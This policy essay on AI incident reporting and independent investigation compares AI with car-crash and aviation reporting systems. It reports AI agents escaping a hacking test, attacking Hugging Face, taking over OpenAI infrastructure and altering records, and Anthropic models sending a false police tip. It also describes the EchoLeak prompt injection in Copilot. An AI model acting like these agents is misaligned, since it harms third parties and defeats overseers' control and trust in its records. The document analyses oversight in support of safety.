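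Ford's case shows that a company can hold data about a crash and still not know that the crash happened. On 3 March 2024, a Ford using BlueCruise hit a stationary car in Philadelphia, and two people died. One of Ford's data programmes had recorded BlueCruise in hands-free mode 23 seconds before the impact. Another held data from the car's automatic emergency call, including the fact that the airbags had deployed. Together, these facts made the crash reportable. Ford learned of it only on 4 April, 32 days later, when the NTSB called after a question from the state police. Ford had learned of the other crash, in San Antonio, from an online forum post nearly two weeks after it happened.

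Ford does not appear to have broken the order in either case, because it reported the crashes once it knew of them. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to require any company that is technically able to receive crash data to look for reportable crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice and said that notice can come from any source. That does not solve the problem, because somebody still has to tell the company. The EU's AI Act has the same weakness, since a provider that never checks for harm may never have to report it. The NTSB proposes a more direct remedy, which is to require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify their makers automatically of reportable crashes.

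### Late, incomplete and missing records

A company with good telemetry can still report crashes late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Tesla should have reported most of these crashes within one or five days of learning of them, according to *US probing delays in Tesla crash reports involving driver assistance systems* (Shepardson, 2025). Tesla had sent many of the reports in a single batch and others one by one. It blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025).

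NHTSA could see the problem from the reports because each one includes the date of the crash, but it can't use them to find crashes that companies never report.

A report can also be on time but misleading. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging.

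California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video Cruise initially showed it ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video to regulators, but that poor internet connections had interrupted it in several meetings and nobody from Cruise had pointed out the dragging.

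California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. NHTSA later imposed a $1.5 million penalty for the incomplete reports. Cruise also agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report, and $112,500 to settle with the state's utilities regulator. These payments totaled about $2.1 million and probably hurt Cruise less than losing the permits. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

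Cruise had the full video from the start, so a shorter deadline would not have helped. Requiring companies to submit the raw video with the report would have been more useful, because regulators could have compared it with the written account.

In the lawsuit *Benavides v. Tesla*, the company said it could not find its record of a fatal crash. In April 2019, two years before the order, a Tesla on Autopilot, the company's older driver assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Evidence at the trial showed that the car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy.

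Experts working for the plaintiffs recovered the data from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla then located the copy on its servers. Tesla denied deliberately hiding the data. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company one-third responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The plaintiffs could challenge Tesla's account because they had the car's computer. They also had the money and time for a lawsuit, which most crash victims do not.

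### Investigations, recalls and public data

NHTSA uses the reports to decide what to investigate. When it began to examine whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving runs red lights, it had six reports under the order of cars that had run a red light and crashed, four of them in crashes that caused injuries. After the investigation expanded to other traffic violations, NHTSA had 14 reports that might be relevant, along with 62 complaints and four media reports. Complaints outnumber crash reports at least partly because the order doesn't require companies to report a car running a red light if there is no crash.

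In May 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's cars, partly because of crashes that the company had reported under the order. A year later Waymo recalled more than 1,200 cars over software that made them hit gates, chains and other barriers.

Journalists also use the public files. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) took its count from them in February, about eight months after the service began. Whether 14 crashes is a high number depends on how far the cars had driven, which the order does not require companies to report. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that companies be required to report mileage. NHTSA answers that the reports are an early warning, not a way to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation.

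Waymo publishes its mileage anyway, with crash data that outsiders can match to NHTSA's files. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared the company's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death.

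Critics usually object that the company supplies the mileage used to calculate its crash rate. Outsiders can check the number of crashes in NHTSA's files, but not the number of miles. Even if Waymo had overstated its mileage by 10%, though, the reduction in its rate of serious crashes would still be about 83%. Its reported mileage would have to be nearly seven times the true figure to eliminate the reduction.

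The human benchmark is easier to dispute, particularly for minor crashes. Many human drivers never report a scraped bumper to the police, so researchers have to estimate how many such crashes are missing from police records, and a higher estimate makes Waymo look safer. They also have to match the benchmark to the roads the robotaxis drive on.

A bigger problem is that companies don't have to publish their mileage. One with poor results can withhold it, and the public then can't turn the count of crashes into a rate. The public incident databases have the same limitation for chatbots.

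Outsiders may also depend on the company for the details of a single crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact. Witnesses to the collision could hardly have measured those speeds.

### What would work for chatbots and agents

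The most useful idea to borrow is a reporting requirement triggered by objective events, such as an airbag deploying. NHTSA chose a broad, objective definition of a crash to limit companies' judgement calls. A law on agents could similarly list events such as entering another organisation's computer system without permission or making an unauthorised payment. OpenAI would then have had to report its agent's breach of the Australian government system without first deciding how serious it was. Because the breach happened in an internal test, the law would also have to cover tests that reach outside systems, much as NHTSA's order covers prototypes on public roads.

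NHTSA also makes each company in the supply chain responsible for reporting a crash or ensuring that another company has done so. A similar rule for AI would give the maker of a medical tool and the developer of the underlying model a reason to tell each other about a patient's death, whereas under EU law the developer might never hear of it.

The 30-second rule would be much harder to adapt for chatbots. If driving software was on just before a crash, there is a fair chance it played some part. A chatbot's bad advice may do harm days later, so a similar rule would need a much longer window. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025. If three in every 1,000 users die each year from any cause, about 49,000 die every week. Even if OpenAI could learn of every death within a week of someone using ChatGPT, reporting them all would make the few relevant ones hard to find. Chatbots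 would need a narrower trigger, such as a complaint from a relative, doctor or coroner that connects the harm to a particular conversation.

Mileage has no good equivalent for chatbots either. Miles driven on city streets are fairly comparable across robotaxi companies, but conversations range from requests for poems to questions about overdoses. A developer could therefore lower its rate of harm per conversation just by attracting more harmless use.

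The largest difference is the evidence outside the company. A serious crash leaves damaged vehicles and injured people, and usually a police record. NHTSA checks police reports, news articles and consumer complaints to see whether companies are reporting what they should.

People can also watch the cars on the street, which reveals failures that don't involve a crash. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of driverless cars about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other emergency workers, including cars that blocked ambulances, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). In October the agency began reviewing a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists three video links as the supporting evidence.

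When a chatbot gives one user dangerous advice, normally nobody else can see it. Agents are a little closer to cars, because a break-in by an agent can leave traces in the victim's own log, although the traces may not show whose agent it was. Crash investigators have a similar problem, because they can tell from a wreck that a crash happened but not that software was driving. The NTSB says that without Ford's help, neither it nor the local police could have established whether BlueCruise was on.

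The plaintiffs in the Benavides case didn't have to rely on the company for the data because the car's computer still held traces of it. A chatbot user has only her saved chats. If the developer says that its own records no longer exist, her experts have no hardware to examine for traces of them.

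## Independent investigation when the developer controls access

An outside expert who wants to know why a chatbot or agent failed usually has to get the evidence from the company that runs it. The company can refuse or choose what the expert sees. European regulators and American courts can force a company to hand over more, but they have been much slower than the best-known voluntary inquiry.

### What an investigator needs

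*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System causes come from how companies trained or built the agent, including the code that connects the model to its tools. Contextual causes come from the particular task, such as a misleading web page or a broken tool. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking a figure. The term "cognitive" does not imply that an agent has a human-like mind. A single failure can have causes in all three groups.

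To tell them apart, an investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of the tools the agent used. Suppose the furniture shop's assistant pays £400 to a customer who was owed £40. The connecting code may have dropped the decimal point from "40.0", the shop's database may have held the wrong price, or the model may have used the total for the whole order by mistake. Each kind of evidence helps to separate these explanations:

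| Evidence | Code dropped the decimal point (system) | Database held the wrong price (contextual) | Model used the order total (cognitive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity log | The model wrote 40.0, but the payment request was for 400 | The model received a price of £400 | The model received the right price, but its written reasoning refers to the total |
| System documentation and access | The change log shows a recent edit to the code | The model requests £40 in reruns with the right price | The model often repeats the mistake in reruns with the same inputs |
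| Details of tools | No fault in the database | The database entry was wrong that day | No fault in the database |

Investigators can learn a lot from the log, but they may not find the underlying cause. If the model keeps confusing item prices with order totals, the fault could lie in its training or in vague instructions from the shop. A model's written reasoning also doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Even a developer with full access can struggle to identify the cause. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering in April 2025, the company could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined badly.

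Reruns are useful because they test an explanation. The model's output varies between runs, so a single rerun proves little. But if the model requested £400 in 30 of 100 reruns with the original inputs, and in none of 100 with the corrected price, the wrong price in the database would probably be the cause. These reruns require the same model version and settings, which often only the developer can supply.

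Public information about an incident rarely shows why the AI system failed. In 2025, researchers found a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. Hidden instructions in an email could make it reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices explained what an attacker could do. But Ezell and colleagues point out that outsiders still can't tell whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from its user, or identified the text as malicious and complied anyway. A fix for one of these faults might not work for the other.

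Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact system version and a redacted log, while the company keeps the full log for investigators who ask for it. They also recommend that companies keep logs longer for agents that can do more damage, such as those that can make purchases.

### What METR asked for and what OpenAI allowed

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published its own proposals in late July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during tests. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants developers to log agents' misbehaviour systematically and wants independent researchers to lead the investigation of the worst cases, or at least review it in depth.

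Investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning changed, and whether the agents deceived people or would have done worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned remedy would address it. They could test a suspected cause with an ablation, removing part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

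OpenAI agreed to a narrower one on 29 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe the terms. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. The access they got was well short of METR's proposals:

| METR's proposal for a full investigation | The inquiry at OpenAI |
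|---|---|
| Run every model involved | No access to the main model |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a fuller set only on the last visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Search the training data for similar behaviour | Training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones METR had already proposed, and OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The questions did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and remedies worked. The inquiry could therefore describe the agents' actions and reasoning in detail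 but reveal little about what Ezell and colleagues call system causes.

The missing model accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack and said its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody on the team could rerun the model under slightly different conditions to see what set off the behaviour.

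OpenAI's choice of transcripts also mattered. On the first two visits the team had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. Wijk and colleagues noted in their drafts that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back. On the third visit, in mid-August, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, including some the team already had, from a simple search for agents that had used the improvised message board. The team estimated that it now had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Cotra said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. If OpenAI had allowed only the two days it first offered, the public would have read a substantially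 different account.

Three people could not read all of this in six days. Even at 12 hours a day, they would have had about ten minutes per transcript. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process), and a person would need roughly 50 hours to read a million tokens. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made mistakes that the team missed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously. Agents had also altered some of the records.

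OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed no more than 30 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning in the public version of the report, while the private version contained more than 100. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report noted it.

### The case for and against the arrangement

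Wijk and colleagues' main defence of the arrangement is that it produced an outside account while OpenAI was still investigating. They found OpenAI's staff forthcoming and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits to analyse the transcripts. They acknowledge that METR depends on good relationships with developers and that they didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. These concerns affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

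Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, give OpenAI credit for inviting outsiders and accept that there could be legitimate reasons for the limits on the inquiry. But they argue that a company with a lot at stake should not decide who investigates it and what they see. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, where Greenblatt works, told reporters that the inquiry covered only a small part of what had happened, and arguably not the most important part. He considers the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure more informative, and much of that fell outside the agreed dates. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee now at the AI Now Institute, pointed out that outside experts examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also have trade secrets.

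One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong said that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI could refuse access next time. This seems too harsh, since the published findings are unflattering to OpenAI and the investigators disclose the gaps in their report. But the worry about future access is sound, because investigators may take it into account even if the company never threatens to refuse it. The investigators' own account of how they made their decisions supports this concern.

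Later agreements have improved on these terms. METR is also investigating break-ins that Claude models carried out during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an initial eight-week agreement that covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic noticed a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, from a test in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious.

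In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access comparable to that of its own risk staff. They may publish without prior approval, subject to redactions for things like customer data and details of model design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic could have vetoed an earlier review of its August risk report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). It redacted nothing from that review, but a right of veto makes it hard to judge a company's record because readers would not see any review the company blocked.

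OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at the company for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An employee's tip can therefore guide the assessment but might never appear in the report, although Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a claim. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

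All of these arrangements are voluntary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can examine and publish.

### Regulators and courts

Compulsory routes can get evidence from a company that doesn't want to share it. This is how they compare with the inquiry at OpenAI:

| Route | What it can obtain | From whom | Speed |
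|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary inquiry at OpenAI | What the company agrees to show | The developer | Public report four weeks after the first visit |
| EU request for information | Documents and written answers | Developers of general-purpose models | Deadline set in each request |
| EU evaluation of a model | Access to the model, including source code | Developers of general-purpose models | No known use so far |
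| Lawsuit | Relevant records, and testimony under oath | The developer, and others by subpoena | Often years |
| Investigation board | Records, equipment and testimony, if a law allows it | Anyone who holds evidence | About two years for a recent US car crash |

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand the documents and other information it needs to check whether the developer of a general-purpose model complies with the Act. According to Mondaq, each request must state its purpose and a deadline, and the developer risks a fine if its answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading.

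The first requests, in late August 2026, concerned general practices. Specific questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins followed on 6 November, 108 days after OpenAI announced the attack on Hugging Face. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. She added that companies are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. This is a basic weakness of written questions, because even a regulator that can fine companies for hiding information can't get answers they don't have.

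Article 92 goes further and lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself, either because the information it has gathered is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model and its source code. A regulation with the practical details took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings* reports that the draft also covered model weights and infrastructure. This power could fill the largest gap in the METR and Redwood inquiry, since the Commission could demand a working copy of the main model if OpenAI still has one. However, Article 92 focuses on the model, so an investigator might still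 need a separate request for the logs of a past incident.

The Commission does not seem to have used Article 92 yet. On 4 December a spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December or January. The Commission is still building secure environments to test models itself, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Part of the delay is understandable, since its powers over these developers began only on 2 August.

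The Act's exemption for research and testing could also hinder the Commission's inquiry. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports a Commission official's view that the Act can still apply when a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. Until the Commission or a court settles this, the Commission's position is weakest for the kind of incident it is asking about.

American regulators have less legal authority, because the state laws on frontier models probably don't cover the attack. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) suggests that Congress ask every developer how often its internal agents exceeded their authorised limits in the past year, and how many of those cases it disclosed to anyone.

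A lawsuit can expose much more of a company's files. In an American civil case, each side can demand relevant records from the other, question its employees under oath, and subpoena evidence from outsiders such as a cloud host. Someone suing over a chatbot's harm could seek the full conversation, the safety flags it raised, earlier test results, and the emails in which staff discussed known problems. No voluntary inquiry has offered all of that. The family may already have some of this evidence. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, found his ChatGPT conversations on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. But such a family lacks the company's evidence, including what its software flagged and what its staff knew.

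The main drawback of lawsuits is delay. Federal rules normally give a company 30 days to answer a request for documents, but the requests usually start only after the first procedural steps, and the company can contest them. The New York Times and other publishers needed about two years to obtain 20 million ChatGPT conversations, and they had the money to keep litigating. Courts also order disclosure to settle a dispute between two parties, not to inform the public. Judges often restrict what the party that obtains confidential records may do with them, and a settlement can end the search before anyone has established the cause. British Columbia's suit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting may reveal more than most, because a government has both the money to continue and a reason to make the facts public.

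### A board on the model of air accident investigation

Dixon and Frase's 2024 report for Georgetown University's CSET recommends an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents, look for their root causes and make safety recommendations. The idea comes from transport, where boards such as the NTSB investigate accidents.

The NTSB can demand records and testimony, but it cannot fine anyone or write regulations. American law bars litigants from using the board's conclusions about the cause as evidence in a suit for damages, which makes it a little easier for companies to be candid. The manufacturer usually takes part because it understands its product best, but the board leads the investigation and controls what the participants publish. In April 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had released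 information that the board had not yet checked. (Tesla said that it had chosen to leave.) OpenAI, by contrast, could redact the report of an investigation into its own conduct.

An AI board with similar powers could choose which dates and questions to investigate and collect evidence from the developer, the deployer and the victim. For the attack on Hugging Face, it could have compared OpenAI's transcripts with Hugging Face's logs and traced the agents' activity back to May. Its staff would not need a developer's invitation to take part in the next investigation.

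An AI investigation board would probably be slower than METR. The NTSB's report on the fatal Ford crash in Philadelphia came out two years after the crash, and an AI developer might replace a model several times in that period. International aviation rules partly address this delay by calling for a preliminary report within 30 days, and an AI board could do the same. The board would also need a threshold for deciding which incidents to investigate. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 cases in which agents at four large developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder, and a board that spent months on each would quickly fall behind.

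Regulators require aircraft to carry recorders, which often survive a crash. AI developers usually keep their logs for only 30 days, so a board with the power to demand them would often find them already deleted unless a law also required developers to keep them longer.

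## Why developers report or stay silent, and what the public sees

People outside the company can't investigate an incident that only the developer knows about. Whether they learn of it depends partly on what the developer stands to lose by telling them.

### What a purely self-interested firm would do

Consider a firm that cares only about money. Reporting an incident costs it lawyers' fees and staff time, and perhaps also customers and lawsuits. Staying silent costs nothing unless someone finds out. The firm therefore reports if

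C < p × (F + L)

where C is the cost of reporting, p is the chance that someone discovers an unreported incident, F is the penalty for failing to report it, and L is the liability and other losses that discovery would bring.

As an illustration, say that reporting costs $5 million. The maximum fine under California's law is $1 million, so the fine alone is never enough. Even if discovery were certain, a firm that faced no other consequences would save $4 million by staying silent. The other losses have to make up the difference, and they have to be larger when discovery is less likely:

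| Chance of discovery | Other losses needed before reporting is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 100% | More than $4 million |
| 50% | More than $9 million |
| 10% | More than $49 million |
| 1% | More than $499 million |

The $3 million fine for repeat violations in New York and Illinois would not change the result. The EU's rules for general-purpose models could, because a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million. If it expected the maximum fine, it would report whenever the chance of discovery exceeded about 0.8%. But fines apply only to incidents the law covers, so the fine F is zero for most near misses.

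Weak enforcement also reduces a firm's incentive to prevent harm. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a reporting duty makes a vendor work harder at prevention. The size of the effect depends on the probability that a reportable incident reaches the regulator in usable form, multiplied by the scale of the enforcement that follows. If either is close to zero, the duty has little effect on prevention.

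Australia may introduce penalties of its own. After OpenAI took 84 days to notify the government of a breach during an internal test, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, the recommendations include considering a duty to notify the authorities within a set time and penalties for gross non-compliance.

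### Why some companies disclose anyway

OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face during a test, although Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that state law arguably did not require it to. The disclosure is weak evidence of goodwill, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack, called the police and found the name of an OpenAI server. The chance of discovery was high enough that a purely self-interested firm might also have disclosed the attack.

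Anthropic's disclosures are harder to explain this way. During tests, its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and visa applications to the State Department. Nobody had acted on the tip or the applications, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet about them. It may have spoken up partly to protect its reputation for caution, which a concealed incident would damage more than a disclosed one. Anthropic also filed for a stock market listing in October, the month it told both organisations, and a company about to sell shares has a lot to lose if investors discover that it hid a problem.

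Employees make secrets harder to keep. If 12 people know about an incident and each independently has a 5% chance of telling a regulator or journalist, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. About a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account, and The Wall Street Journal later reported the debate.

Customers may encourage or discourage reporting. A bank might drop a supplier that reports a data leak, or trust it more than a competitor that never reports anything. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. A compulsory rule reduces this disadvantage because competitors have to report too.

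Fear of lawsuits can also stop a company from learning from its own failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how, after a cyberattack, insurers and their clients sometimes turn to lawyers rather than safety engineers, then suppress the technical findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The same could easily happen with AI incidents.

### How aviation persuades people to report

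American aviation has a system that gives people a selfish reason to report. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia, and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts how the crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began operating in April 1976.

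The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, helps fund the system, but NASA runs it. NASA cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences, and the FAA expected more people to report to a neutral body that could protect their identities.

The ASRS report form has a strip for the reporter's name and contact details. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts screen each report within five working days, and that an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip as a dated receipt, removes other identifying details and eventually destroys the original report. When a report reveals a hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. After one alert about taxiway markings, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge and move a painted X that was hard to see in bad weather.

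The reporter also gets limited protection from punishment. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the regulator does not use these reports as evidence against anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or licence suspension on four conditions:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
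2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have been aware of it.

NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still on them. The FAA says NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

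Pilots lose almost nothing by reporting a mistake, and a report can spare them a penalty they might face if someone else noticed it. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million so far.

The fourth condition also prevents pilots from gaining time by failing to look, because the 10 days can start when the pilot should have noticed. The AI reporting laws are weaker here, because their deadlines start when a company discovers an incident or becomes aware of it.

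### Whether the system would work for AI

Anonymity would be much harder to protect for AI developers than for pilots. Thousands of pilots could have misheard a particular kind of instruction, but only a few companies train the most capable models. Readers could identify OpenAI from a report about an agent that escaped from a hacking test and attacked a platform for sharing models, even if the report didn't name the company. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends replacing written accounts with broad categories that each contain enough reports. This protects the reporter but removes much of what other developers could learn. They would not have learned from a category such as "agent left its test environment" that OpenAI's agents had been exchanging notes on a message board.

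Individual engineers' identities would be easier to protect than companies', because hundreds of people may work on the same systems. A neutral body could accept engineers' reports and keep their names from both the employer and the regulator, even if readers could guess which company was involved.

Another objection is that the reporter would often be the wrongdoer. Pilots also report their own mistakes, but a pilot gains nothing by misunderstanding an instruction and may die as a result. A developer can save money by skipping a safeguard, and others usually bear the harm. If reporting brought immunity, a company could skip safeguards and then avoid penalties by reporting the incidents that followed.

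Aviation's exclusions would only partly solve this. For the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deliberately turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, but it did not intend the agents to escape. Lawyers could dispute whether the incident was inadvertent. The five-year condition would also fit poorly, since a single past violation could exclude a company that runs thousands of agents.

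A confidential system makes the most sense for near misses. A near miss has no victim who could sue and usually carries no fine, so F and L are both close to zero. A regulator can then do little to encourage reports except make them easier and safer to file. GovAI's 2026 recommendations fit this approach. According to Hoefer, the think tank wants reporting rules to cover near misses and governments to find ways to encourage candid, early reports.

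*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests offering firms that disclose near misses some protection from liability, or "good faith" credits with regulators. The value of a credit depends on the size of the fines. If California promised to halve a company's next $1 million fine, and the company thought it had a 10% chance of receiving one, the credit would be worth $50,000, which may not cover the engineering time needed to disclose a near miss. Halving a possible EU fine of $600 million would be worth $3 million even if the chance of the fine were 1%.

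A reporting system can protect people who report near misses and still require reports of actual harm. European aviation law combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with non-punitive treatment of reporters and the removal of identifying details, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* suggests a similar approach for Article 73 of the AI Act. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the example of compulsory reporting by developers alongside voluntary reporting by downstream users. It adds that reporting systems may work better with safe harbours, rules that shield reporters from some penalties.

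So far AI companies have mainly shared information with one another. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, distinguishes this from incident reporting, which means formally notifying a government authority. Its members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to exchange information about capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, flaws that could compromise safety or security, and unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them.

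This addresses the failure that preceded the TWA crash, when a warning stayed inside one airline. But the agreement covers only national security and public safety risks, so it probably excludes a case in which a chatbot recommends a fatal dose to one user. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, found in late 2025 that it was unclear how the companies used the agreement. A separate industry alliance called SAFE was still consulting on its plans in August 2026. According to TinyFish, a technology newsletter, reports would go to the alliance itself rather than to a neutral recipient, and companies that disclose would have no formal protection.

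Governments may set up an exchange of their own. On 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a small international pilot, citing aviation as a model. The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* reports that he wants participating countries to agree first on common incident categories and then on how to share details securely. He also pointed out that governments and businesses that use AI encounter failures and near misses, so developers need not be the only source of reports.

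### What reaches the public

How much the public learns about an incident depends heavily on which route the report takes:

| Route | What the public can see | When |
|---|---|---|
| Report to California | Anonymised totals and summaries | Yearly from 2027 |
| Report to New York | Anonymised totals and summaries | Yearly from 2028 |
| Voluntary federal practices | Details the company considers appropriate | "As early as feasible" |
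| Company's own publication | Whatever the company selects | When it chooses |
| Car crash report to NHTSA | Individual crashes, with the company named | Monthly |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must omit anything from its yearly summary that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, or public safety or national security. New York also exempts the reports, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, and Illinois has changed its freedom of information law to protect some of the material.

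These summaries may contain very little because the state laws cover only extreme events. California could easily receive no reports in a year, and readers of an empty summary could not tell whether nothing had happened, nobody had noticed, or a company had failed to report. If the state received one report, removing the company's name would hardly hide its identity, because an event that serious would probably have been in the news.

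Officials can see more than the public. California may pass individual reports to its legislature, its governor, relevant state agencies and the federal government. New York's office may share its own reports with other government bodies, and the shared copies remain exempt from disclosure under the New York State Senate's text of the law.

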